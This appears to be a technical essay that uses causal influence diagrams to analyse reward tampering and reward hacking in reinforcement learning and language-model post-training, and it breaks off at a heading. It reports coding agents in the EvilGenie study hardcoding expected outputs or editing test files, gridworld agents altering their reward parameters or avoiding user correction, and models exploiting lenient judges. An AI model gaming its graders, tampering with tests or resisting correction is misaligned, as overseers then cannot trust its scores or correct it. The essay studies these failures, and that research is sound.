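# Causal influence diagrams of the reward process in language-model post-training and agentic environments

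## Influence diagrams and the reward tampering model

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what an agent chooses, which quantity it tries to maximize, and how the variables in between connect the two. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities developed the method between 2019 and 2021, mostly on small examples, some of them grids a few squares wide. One of their concerns was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward. If the agent can interfere with whatever computes its reward, it might earn more reward that way than by doing its task.

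Coding agents, language models that write and run programs over many steps, are a clear example. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave such agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, the agent works in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution on those cases and reports which ones failed. The agent can view, edit and run all four files, so it can write a correct program, but it can also copy expected outputs into its program or alter the test files. Gabor and colleagues made the folder this permissive on purpose, and they held out up to ten test cases per problem to catch programs that pass only the visible ones.

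The test files here are part of the grader, which is everything that turns the agent's final result into a score. A diagram of the case should show which parts of the folder the agent could gain from influencing. It should also distinguish a read path, where the grader's contents inform the agent's actions, from an edit path, where the agent's actions change the grader.

### Nodes, arrows and information links

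The influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) show the agent's decisions as squares, its utilities as diamonds, and all other variables, called chance nodes, as circles. Each utility node holds a real number, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of the utility nodes. Solid arrows run into chance and utility nodes and represent direct causal influence. Dotted arrows, called information links, run into decision nodes and mean that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides. In running text, a solid arrow appears as → and an information link as ⇢.

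The arrows never form a loop. Each chance or utility node has a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. For a decision node, the agent chooses the distribution, called a policy π(A | Pa_A), which gives the probability of each action A for each possible value of its parents Pa_A. The policy can depend only on these parents. In the coding case, leaving out a dotted arrow from the withheld test cases to the agent's actions would mean that the agent never gets to read them.

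Conventions differ slightly between papers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) requires that no arrow leave a utility node. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) omits this rule because it makes some situations awkward to model. For instance, modeling an agent that learns from its earlier rewards requires an information link from each reward to a later action. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) used the notation to formalize the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

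### The path criterion

*Agent Incentives* works through a recommender system that picks posts for a user and aims for clicks. Its designers want the system to suit posts to the user's interests, and they do not want it to make the user more predictable by changing those interests. Four nodes carry the argument: a model M of the user's opinions, the decision P about which posts to show, the user's opinions O after reading them, and the clicks C, which are the utility. The arrows are M ⇢ P, P → O, P → C and O → C. (The published diagram has a fifth node, for the user's original opinions.)

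An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forwards, leads from the decision through X to a utility node. The opinions O meet this condition because of the path P → O → C. The model M is an input to the decision, and no arrow leads back to it from the posts, so the choice of posts cannot change M and the condition fails.

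The designers could instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model. This removes the arrow from O into the utility, and with it the incentive to change opinions. The fix depends on the model predicting the clicks of the original user. If the model has learned from clicks that earlier posts had already influenced, the effect of posts on opinions enters the reward again through the training data.

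Formally, let 𝒰 be the total utility, pa^D what the agent observes, and X_d the value X would take if the agent chose d. The incentive exists when, for every optimal policy π*,

```
E_π*[ 𝒰_{X_d} | pa^D ]  ≠  E_π*[ 𝒰 | pa^D ]
```

The left side is the expected utility in a hypothetical case where X responds to d and everything else responds to the policy's actual decision. In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this more intuitively by supposing that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through all other routes. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

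One half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's choice does not affect X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever the probabilities in the diagram. The other half shows that any graph with a path from the decision through X to utility has some set of functions and probabilities for which the incentive exists.

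A missing path in the graph rules out the incentive for every choice of probabilities, but a path that is present only permits the incentive for some choice. The actual probabilities may not produce it, since a variable can ignore its parent entirely. The graph doesn't specify these probabilities, so someone has to supply them separately.

*EvilGenie* shows how much that ingredient can matter. Its folder has the same files and permissions for every problem, so one graph fits them all. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hardcoded test cases in 0.7% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 2.5 Pro) in none. On the nine problems whose tests reject some correct answers, Codex hardcoded test cases in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. The sample is small, but the direction is unsurprising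 because other routes to a score are worth more when an honest solution earns little.

The criterion has further limits, and several of them matter for coding agents:

- It gives a yes or a no. It cannot rank two incentives by strength.
- It covers gains, and an agent may change a variable without gaining from it. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues put this down to a trained habit of cleaning up, since the deletion did nothing for the score.
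- It describes optimal policies. A trained model may fall short of one, or behave in ways that no optimal policy would.
- It is only as good as the graph. If the agent can in fact write to a file and the diagram omits that arrow, the diagram rules out an incentive that exists.

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges this last dependence and adds that causal relationships often follow from design choices, which the designer knows. That is reasonable for a reward computed in a simulated grid.

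The theorem also covers only one decision, but an agent acting over many steps makes many. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend it. An analyst can hold every decision but one to a fixed policy, or treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision. The other policies may adapt, which undermines the first approach. The second loses track of which action an incentive belongs to and fails when several agents are involved. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with actor-critic systems, in which one component picks actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world for reward, even though it has no such incentive under the single-decision criterion. What counts as the decision for a language model is a separate question.

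### A reward function that can change

The 2021 tampering paper starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step t the world is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and the next state depends on both. The usual version has one reward function, which the designer has written so that more reward means more of the task done. Everitt and colleagues split it in two:

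```
observed reward:   R(S_t; Θ^R_t)
intended reward:   R(S_t; Θ^R_*)
```

Θ^R_t is the implemented reward function, which produces the reward R_t at time t, and Θ^R_* is the function that would encourage the intended task. R itself stays fixed and takes Θ as a parameter. Θ^R_t can change between steps, and its next value depends on its current value, the intended function, the state and the agent's action, so the model can represent both the user's corrections and the agent's interference.

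The first action can affect the second reward in two ways. The agent can change the state of the world, A_1 → S_2 → R_2, or it can change the reward function, A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2. Longer versions of both paths reach R_3. Users care about the states and rarely about the reward function itself, so they want the agent to earn its reward through S_2. But the objective doesn't favour that path, which leads to the paper's Claim 1 that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The claim is qualified with "may" for the reason already given, and also because of a trivial exception in which the reward function already assigns the maximum everywhere, so the agent has nothing to gain by tampering.

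An agent can influence Θ^R_t without tampering with it, for example by asking the user for a correction, which changes the reward function in a way the user wants. The paper therefore adds *intended-RF conditions*, a set of state-action pairs under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the function's source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. Reward function tampering means influencing the implemented function by violating some of these conditions.

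The paper's example is a small gridworld, a simulation in which the agent moves between squares and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. Two further squares hold the reward parameters, and the reward at time t is

```
R_t = Θ^R_diamond,t · (diamonds in goal area) + Θ^R_rock,t · (rocks in goal area)
```

Each parameter flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square. The initial setting is wrong: it rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. A user stands on another square, and a visit there sets the parameters to their intended values. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter squares. Putting some cases into the equation shows where the incentive comes from:

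| In the goal area | Initial setting (rock +1, diamond −1) | After the user's correction (rock −1, diamond +1) | Both at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| one rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| one of each | 0 | 0 | +2 |

An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. This violates both conditions and gives the agent a higher observed reward than it could get by doing the task.

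An ordinary Markov decision process does not distinguish tampering from any other change of state. The two parameter squares are like any others until someone specifies that they are the reward function and which ways of changing them are legitimate. The same is true of the folder in *EvilGenie*, where this is harder to specify.

### Tampered inputs and gaming

An agent can also corrupt the reward function's input instead of the function itself. To model this, the tampering paper drops the assumption that the reward function has access to the full state. The function instead receives an observation O_t, which depends on the state and on a variable Θ^O_t that describes how task-relevant features of the world appear in the observation. Some changes in that relationship are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera image changes. RF-input tampering occurs when the agent pushes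 the relationship outside its intended range, through the path A1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2.

In the matching gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a view of four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to that view by visiting a particular square. The paper compares these fakes to small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Sharing the view slightly restrains the agent because it needs accurate observations to plan. If the reward function had its own separate input, the agent would lose this restraint and have a stronger incentive to tamper.

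The two kinds of tampering differ in which of two functions they affect. The implemented reward function takes a concrete string of bits, and a designer can query it at will. The function that produces those bits is much harder to query because its input is the world itself.

An agent can game a reward function without altering the function or its inputs, by going to states that receive an unintended high score. The tampering paper uses the term "gaming" inconsistently. Its introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering, but it later calls RF-input tampering a type of gaming. The terms stay distinct if gaming covers only unintended reward obtained when the function and its inputs are unaltered.

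Gaming in that narrow sense follows the path A1 → S2 → R2, which is also the path of honest work. The criterion cannot distinguish the two because they differ in which states the reward function favours, and the arrows do not show that. *EvilGenie* does not use influence diagrams, but its categories can be placed on one if the visible test files count as the implemented reward function. An edit to those files then acts on Θ^R_2. A program that guesses a fixed output for large inputs, and passes because the tests seldom check such inputs, acts on S2, as a correct program does. The tampering paper accepts the general point and leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

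### What the model assumes

The paper's best-known remedy for reward function tampering is current-RF optimization, which it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work. At step k, the agent evaluates its predicted future with its current reward function, Θ^R_k, even if that function later changes. Changing the function no longer raises the score directly, but it can still affect the score through the path A1 → Θ^R_2 → A2 → S3 → R3, because a different reward function would change the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account has reason to protect its current function from correction, and in the gridworld it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function would govern all its later actions has no such reason, and it gathers diamonds as intended without avoiding the user or touching the parameter squares.

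These results rest on assumptions that appear as missing arrows in the diagram. The implemented reward function is *private*, meaning that it does not affect the state directly, so there is no arrow Θ^R_t → S_t′ to any state. It is also *uninformative*, meaning that knowing the reward functions so far does not help to predict the next state. Rewards are *state-based*, so the reward for step t depends on the state at t and the function doing the evaluating, not on what the reward function has become by then. The paper also assumes discrete time, well-defined channels for actions and observations, and online learning of a fixed task, with the agent learning in the same environment that computes its rewards. These assumptions are natural when the reward function is a program on a nearby computer, which is the paper's typical case, but less obviously so when it is a file in the agent's own folder.

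### Rewards in post-training

Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models mainly in post-training, the training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes rewards computed by a deterministic program, such as one that checks whether tests pass, from rewards computed by a reward model, a neural network that usually learns to score responses from preference comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training a reward model on 100,000 to 500,000 pairs of responses to score the preferred response in each pair above the other. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers the use of a judge model to check responses against weighted criteria where no deterministic check is in place. For repository-level coding tasks, the environments in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) supply an issue and a software project at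 a fixed earlier version, and the reward comes from hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. An episode is one attempt at one task. Episodes typically run in a container, an isolated set of files and processes, though Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a lighter substitute in *SWE-MiniSandbox*. The agent's workspace is whatever it can read or change where the episode runs. In the training system that *Sandman* (2026) describes, the agent runs commands and edits files over many turns until it stops. The trainer then extracts the changes, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there to get the reward. A learning algorithm updates the model's weights from groups of graded episodes while other episodes are still running. A training round consists of a batch of episodes and the update that follows it, so the model that starts the next round's episodes differs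 slightly from the one that earned the last round's rewards.

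## What counts as one decision and one reward in post-training

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an action is one move, and a reward follows every move. A coding agent has no equally obvious unit of action. It writes tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text, and some stretches of tokens form a tool call, a command that a program outside the model executes. An episode may contain dozens of tool calls, and a training run includes many rounds of episodes. Anyone drawing an influence diagram has to choose one of these levels for the decision node, and one number for the utility node, before asking where the reward function goes.

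Everitt and colleagues assume discrete time steps in the tampering paper, which fit tool calls fairly well because the workspace changes mostly when a call runs. Their model also requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action, so the state must be defined broadly. For example, a program that the agent starts in the background keeps running between calls, and a state that lists only files would omit it.

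### One episode at three levels

Take an episode with two tool calls. The agent reads a task statement X and makes a call A1, which may read or change files in its folder. It sees the output O2, makes a second call A2 and stops. The test files in the folder then produce a single score R. S_t stands for the program files and Θ^R_t for the test files, which play the part of the implemented reward function. The diagrams below are constructions from the 2021 definitions, not published figures. With each tool call as a decision, the arrows are:

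```
X ⇢ A1
A1 → S2 → S3 → R
A1 → Θ^R_2 → Θ^R_3 → R
A1 → O2,  S2 → O2,  Θ^R_2 → O2
X ⇢ A2,  A1 ⇢ A2,  O2 ⇢ A2
A2 → S3,  A2 → Θ^R_3
```

Either call can change the test files, so there are two edit paths, A1 → Θ^R_2 → Θ^R_3 → R and A2 → Θ^R_3 → R. On the read path, Θ^R_2 → O2 ⇢ A2 → S3 → R, the first call displays the tests and their contents inform the second. The tampering model also has the path A1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2, because it has a reward at every time step. The coding episode lacks this path because its only reward comes after the last call, so an edit that A1 makes and A2 reverses has no effect on the score. For the same reason, when the agent runs the tests itself, the result is part of O2, not a reward, even if the trainer later runs the same tests and gets the same result.

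At the token level, A1 and A2 become chance nodes, each the string that its tokens spell out:

```
X ⇢ y1 ⇢ … ⇢ yn        y1, …, yn → A1 → S2, Θ^R_2, O2
O2 ⇢ z1 ⇢ … ⇢ zm       z1, …, zm → A2 → S3, Θ^R_3
```

Each token also has information links from all the text before it. Every path remains, and a copy of each one now starts at every token of the call. The path criterion then permits an incentive on the test files at a token that only closes a quotation mark, as well as at the token that names the file.

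Tokens that the model writes as reasoning before it issues a call have no arrow to A1 and affect the score only through later tokens. An optimal policy can be any function of what the agent has seen, however complicated, so an agent that still has its whole context gains nothing by writing notes to itself. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) similarly shows, with a small example, that a later decision need not observe an earlier one by the same agent if the agent can fix the earlier one at its best value. Real models often do better when they reason first, because each token gets only a limited amount of computation. The token diagram leaves out that limit, so reasoning has no value in it.

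The whole policy for the episode can also be the decision. Call it Π. The two calls are then chance nodes that carry out what Π prescribes:

```
Π → A1,  Π → A2
X → A1;  X, A1, O2 → A2
A1 → S2, Θ^R_2, O2
A2 → S3, Θ^R_3
S2 → S3;  Θ^R_2 → Θ^R_3;  S2, Θ^R_2 → O2
S3, Θ^R_3 → R
```

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) similarly uses one decision node for a strategy and a chance node for each occasion on which the player applies it. In the coding episode, the dotted arrows become solid because Π fixes a reply to every possible output before any output arrives. This adds the directed path Π → A1 → O2 → A2 → S3 → R, so the criterion permits an incentive on what the agent gets to see. It permits no incentive on the original test files Θ^R_1, because no arrow leads back to them.

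This diagram has a single decision, so the 2021 theorem applies to it directly. Everitt and colleagues name the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process as a case that single-decision diagrams cover. The drawback is that incentives no longer belong to particular calls. For example, if developers make the test files read-only after the first call, the arrow A2 → Θ^R_3 is deleted. The second call then loses its edit path in the tool-call diagram, but in the policy diagram Π still reaches Θ^R_3 through A1 and Θ^R_2, and the conclusion about the test files stays the same.

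### Episode return and baselines

Policy-gradient algorithms, a standard family for reinforcement learning on language models, adjust the weights to raise the expected return of an episode. The return G is the sum of the episode's rewards, which in the coding case is just R. Writing h_t for everything the model has read and written before action a_t, the textbook formulas are:

```
J(π)  = E_π[ G ]
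∇J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t) · (G − b) ]
```

The second line describes one training step. The algorithm samples episodes and makes each action in them more likely if G exceeds b and less likely if G falls short of it. The number b is the baseline, and G − b is an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an episode went than expected. Baselines make the estimate of the gradient less noisy. They do not change its average, because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

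```
Σ_a π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | h) · b  =  b · ∇ Σ_a π(a | h)  =  b · ∇1  =  0
```

Subtracting a baseline from the reward also does not change which of two policies is better. If one policy passes 60% of episodes and another 40%, a baseline of 0.5 makes their average rewards +0.1 and −0.1, which are still 0.2 apart. A baseline that varies from task to task shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount, as long as the policy does not affect which tasks come up.

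Many systems use a group mean as the baseline. The model attempts the same task k times, and the algorithm subtracts the average score of the group. In a group of four with scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The average includes the attempt's own score, which seems to break the rule that b must not depend on the action, but a line of algebra repairs this:

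```
G_i − mean(all k)  =  ((k − 1)/k) · (G_i − mean(the other k − 1))
```

The effective baseline is the mean of the other attempts, and the factor (k − 1)/k only shortens the step.

The repair works only if one attempt's actions don't affect the other attempts' scores. If attempts i and j in the same group share a cache or a writable directory, the diagram gains a path A^i → G^j → b, which runs from the actions of i through the score of j to the group's mean score. Suppose that two of four attempts would succeed, so each success gets an advantage of +0.5. If one of them causes the other to fail, its own advantage rises to +0.75, while its score stays at 1 and the group's total falls. The update then reinforces behaviour that lowers the expected return.

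Some group-based algorithms also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which, unlike subtraction, can change the ranking of policies. With scores of 0 or 1 and large groups, a task that the model solves with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), and the average update follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the gradient of p. The sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over two tasks is 4.67 for a policy that solves one task every time and the other 48% of the time, but 4.19 for a policy that solves both 75% of the time, although the second policy has the higher average score (75% against 74%).

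The diagram's utility node should be the return, not the advantage. An advantage node would add arrows from the other attempts in the group. A reader might take these arrows to represent goals of the agent, although the other attempts have no effect on which policy is best when attempts are properly isolated.

The formula also helps with choosing the decision, because on average the update weights each action by the return that follows when the model takes all its later actions under its current policy. A single update is therefore fairly described by the extension of the single-decision theorem that holds the other decisions at a fixed policy. Treating the whole-episode policy as the decision fits the objective that the updates optimize. In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the next action the agent actually takes, may naturally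 account for how a changed reward function will alter later behaviour, while Q-learning, which learns from the best next action available, may naturally ignore it. Policy gradients resemble SARSA in this respect, since they learn from the later actions the model actually takes.

### Influence that no update credits

The fourth candidate for the decision is the weights over a whole training run. Let W1 be the weights in round 1, with superscripts numbering the rounds. The actions and scores of round 1 help to set the weights for round 2, which produce the actions and scores of round 2:

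```
W1 → A^1 → G^1 → W2 → A^2 → G^2
```

There is a directed path from an early episode to a late score. If the weights at the start were the decision and the scores of all rounds were the utility, the criterion would permit an incentive on everything along it, including the weights that later episodes will run on. But training does not choose W1 to maximize the total over the run. It applies an update rule, round by round:

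```
W2 = W1 + α · (G^1 − b) · ∇ log π_W1(A^1)
W3 = W2 + α · (G^2 − b) · ∇ log π_W2(A^2)
```

Here α is the step size. G^2 multiplies the gradient for A^2 but not the gradient for A^1. For example, a toy model has one weight w and chooses "left" with probability 1/(1 + e^−w) and "right" otherwise. It starts at w = 0, with a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0.5. In round 1 the model chooses left, and w rises to 0.25 if the episode scores 1 or falls to −0.25 if it scores 0. In round 2 the model chooses right and scores 0, which adds 0.28 to w after a success in round 1 and 0.22 after a failure. The round-2 update depends on the round-1 score because the algorithm computes it at the weight that round 1 changed. But the algorithm never credits the round-1 action with the round-2 score.

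One round can therefore influence later rounds, but the objective does not reward an agent for acting in round 1 so as to earn more in round 2. An agent that happens to find a way to edit the tests in round 1 may well do it more often in round 2, because round 1's own score reinforced it. The weights belong in the diagram as chance nodes between episodes, and the utility of each decision includes only reward from its own episode. MONA, a training method, goes further and limits the credit for an action to its immediate reward. Retraining a reward model on comparisons of earlier responses gives early rounds another way to affect later scores.

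If developers train eight runs and keep the one with the best final scores, they do select whole runs by late reward, and a diagram with the run as the decision describes that selection. This selection is weak because choosing one run from eight provides at most three bits. The diagram also does not cover a model that tries to shape its later weights for reasons other than its training objective.

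### What later decisions must recall

The 2021 theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but the tool-call diagram has two. The easier half of the theorem, which rules out incentives, still holds if dotted arrows count when tracing chains from any decision to the score. The other half, that every remaining path allows an incentive for some choice of probabilities, does not automatically hold.

The 2022 paper by van Merwijk and colleagues extends a neighbouring result, on the value of information, to several decisions. The value of information of a variable is the extra utility that the agent can attain by observing it. The result covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can choose an optimal rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Formally, the decisions must have an order D^1, …, D^n such that for each i:

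```
Π^{<i}  ⊥  U(D^i)  |  Fa(D^i)
```

Π^{<i} stands for the rules for all earlier decisions, drawn as extra parents of those decisions. U(D^i) is the set of utility nodes downstream of D^i, and Fa(D^i) consists of D^i and its parents. The symbol ⊥ means that the graph has no open path between the two sets once the values on the right of the bar are known.

With the full transcript in context, the two-call episode meets this condition, because the rule behind A1 affects the score only through A1, which the agent knows at A2. Knowing only its past actions would not be enough. If the agent at A2 still had A1 but had lost the task statement X, the rule behind A1 would matter again, because the agent would need it to infer the task from A1. At each later decision, the agent must have access to what it knew and did at earlier ones, or to something that makes that information irrelevant.

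The multi-decision theorem then determines when an observation can be valuable. The analyst repeatedly deletes information links that carry nothing relevant to any utility the decision can still influence. A link from a chance node can have positive value, for some choice of probabilities, if and only if it remains after these deletions. In the coding episode, the link O2 ⇢ A2 remains because the output may reveal the tests, which help determine the score through Θ^R_2 → Θ^R_3 → R. The theorem therefore covers the read path with both calls drawn as decisions. There is no matching result for the edit path, since van Merwijk and colleagues leave instrumental control incentives to future work. For now, an analyst can apply the full theorem to editing only through one of the two single-decision workarounds.

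### Truncated and summarized context

Long episodes can outgrow the context, the text that the model can read at once, and the software around the model may then drop or condense older material. If the transcript of the first call is gone by the time of the second, the diagram loses the links A1 ⇢ A2 and O2 ⇢ A2, and the path from the rule behind A1 through S2 to the score is open. For example, if the task needs two functions and each call can write one, the best second call writes whichever function the first did not. An agent that cannot see its first call can work out which function that is only from the rule it followed. Reversing the order of the decisions does not help, since the best first call depends equally on the rule for the second, so the diagram is no longer soluble.

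The agent could still succeed by always writing the same function first, and training might well find that policy. But the calls can't be analyzed one at a time, because the best rule for each depends on the rule for the other. The agent could also list the folder before continuing. If the listing shows everything about the files that matters for the score, it blocks the path, and the diagram is soluble again even though the agent has forgotten its earlier call. Solubility is a weaker condition than perfect memory, so a workspace can make up for some lost context.

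Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish two kinds of memory loss. A forgetful agent has lost an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. An absent-minded agent does not know whether it has already made the decision, and must therefore follow one shared rule on both occasions. Their standard example is a driver who passes two identical exits, earning 0 for taking the first, 4 for the second and 1 for neither. If she exits with probability q at each junction, her expected payoff is

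```
0·q + 4·(1 − q)·q + 1·(1 − q)²  =  1 + 2q − 3q²
```

which peaks at 4/3 when q = 1/3. Never exiting gives 1 and always exiting gives 0, so she does best by randomizing. A driver who remembered the first junction would earn 4. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomize, whereas an agent with imperfect recall may have one.

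Fox and colleagues do not discuss language models, but the same problem arises when a model's context is cut so severely that the model receives identical text at two points in an episode. The same weights then give the same distribution over replies at both points. An agent that cannot tell whether it has already run a command that should run only once is in the same position as the driver. With the full transcript the problem can't arise, because the context at each call contains the context at every earlier call plus new text.

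Summaries need their own node. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, model economic agents whose memory is a variable in the diagram, with a decision rule for what to retain. In one version the memory holds a single bit, and in another the agent chooses how accurately to remember, with greater accuracy reducing its utility. In the coding episode, a summary M that the model writes is a decision, with links X, A1, O2 ⇢ M and M ⇢ A2. If the surrounding software instead cuts the context by a fixed rule, such as keeping the last few thousand tokens, M is a chance node. Either way, whether M restores solubility depends on what it leaves out. If M omits a change to the test files, the rule behind A1 can still matter for the second call through Θ^R_2 → Θ^R_3 → R.

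### Online or offline training

The tampering paper assumes online learning, which it describes as learning during deployment. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to offline schemes, which gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to further work. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) distinguish online from off-policy learning by which policy generates the data. Online learning deploys the learner's own policy and observes what follows, while off-policy learning uses data from a different policy.

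Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks is online in this second sense. The model being trained produces the episodes, and graders score them as training proceeds. The weights stay roughly fixed within a round, so each episode samples an almost constant policy. Where updates overlap with running episodes, as in the system that *Sandman* describes, some episodes come from slightly older weights, but this mismatch is small compared with learning from an unrelated policy's data. The tampering paper's phrase about learning during deployment fits less well, since deployed models typically have fixed weights and receive no reward. For reward tampering in post-training, the relevant environment is the training container and whatever computes the score.

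Some post-training is offline, for instance when developers fit a model to a fixed set of comparisons or to an earlier model's transcripts. The new model's actions then have no path to the grader, because the scores already exist. The recorded actions did have such a path, so if an earlier agent raised its score by changing its tests, and the developers keep its transcript because of its high score, the new model learns to imitate the change.

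## Reward models, judges and self-grades

So far, test files have produced the score. In much of post-training, a neural network produces it instead, and the network's weights and instructions play the role of Θ^R. The arrows from the agent's actions to Θ^R depend on how developers train the network, when they retrain it and where they store it. The diagrams below are again constructed from the 2021 definitions, except where the text names a published graph.

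### A frozen reward model

In the simplest arrangement, developers finish the reward model before reinforcement learning starts and then leave it alone. For a single response Y to a prompt X, the arrows are:

```
X ⇢ Y
X, Y, Θ^R → R
```

No arrow points to Θ^R, so the path criterion rules out an incentive to influence the weights. The response can still get an undeserved score, which counts as gaming because the response changes neither the function nor the inputs.

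Papers on reward models contain causal graphs of this situation, though not influence diagrams. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates the human intention behind a prompt from "artifacts", the features of a response that have nothing to do with the prompt, and tries to strengthen the arrow from intention to reward. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a chain from the response to surface features, such as length or a confident tone, and from these to the reward model's estimate. Unobserved aspects of preference affect both the estimate and the true preference. If the response becomes the decision and the estimate the utility, the diagram shows a pure form of hacking, because the criterion permits an incentive on the surface features but none on the true preference, which no path from the response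 reaches. The diagram of a reward model that works at all needs another node for the quality of the response, with arrows to both the estimate and the true preference. Only the probabilities then determine whether quality or surface features raise the estimate more.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some gaming is unavoidable even when the agent cannot touch the evaluator. In their model the quality of an output has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K < N. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The designer values dimension i with weight w_i, and the agent behaves as if its own weights were:

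```
λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i     if the evaluation covers dimension i
(1 − λ)·w_i             if it does not
```

Here r_i is the evaluator's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than values absorbed from the designer, drives the agent's behavior. Dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover have the lowest ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's, so the agent puts less effort into them than the designer would want. For example, suppose the designer gives two dimensions a weight of 1 each, the effort budget is 1, quality is the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with weight 1, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. It splits its effort 0.8 to 0.2 instead of evenly, and the total value falls from 1.41 to 1.34.

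The proof holds, but its main assumption, K < N, is stronger than it looks. Wang and Huang justify it by saying that a finite signal cannot represent a richer quality vector without loss. When they answer the objection that one reward model could assess everything at once, they count any single score as K = 1. In the formula above, however, K is the number of dimensions that affect the score, and a single score can depend on all of them. If the score in the example is the sum of both qualities, the agent's weights are 1 and 1, it splits its effort evenly, and nothing is lost. The designer's objective is also a single number, so compressing quality into one score does no harm when the score's weights match the designer's.

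The theorem requires a missing arrow in the diagram, meaning that some quality the designer cares about does not affect the score. This is plausible for most reward models, but someone has to check it for each one. Even without a missing arrow, the evaluator's weights will rarely be exactly proportional to the designer's, so some distortion is likely, though it need not fall on a dimension that the evaluator ignores.

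The same issue affects their second result, that coverage falls toward zero as agents get more tools. They count at least one quality dimension per tool, plus one for each pair of tools that interact, which gives 55 for ten tools if every pair interacts. They argue that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than this count. But a check on the final outcome can respond to many interactions at once. Wang and Huang report no experiments. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker when dimensions improve together. They only conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would produce outputs that are harder to assess, which would reduce the coverage itself.

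Knowing the equilibrium also does little to predict which flaw a model will find first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this with frozen judges, language models that compared an answer to a maths problem with a reference and supplied the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution, such as a stray symbol. For 14 patterns of this kind, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of responses per training step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one.

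Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 training runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The unmodified model almost never produced any of the patterns (19 in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in a preliminary round of fine-tuning. Control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The result therefore concerns the order in which a model adopts patterns it already samples, and does not establish how often those patterns would arise in ordinary training.

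Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, computes advantages by dividing by the spread of the group's scores. In a group of eight, a lone accepted response therefore gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six accepted responses gets about 0.5. The diagram is the same for hard and easy problems, so it doesn't show this difference.

### Human raters

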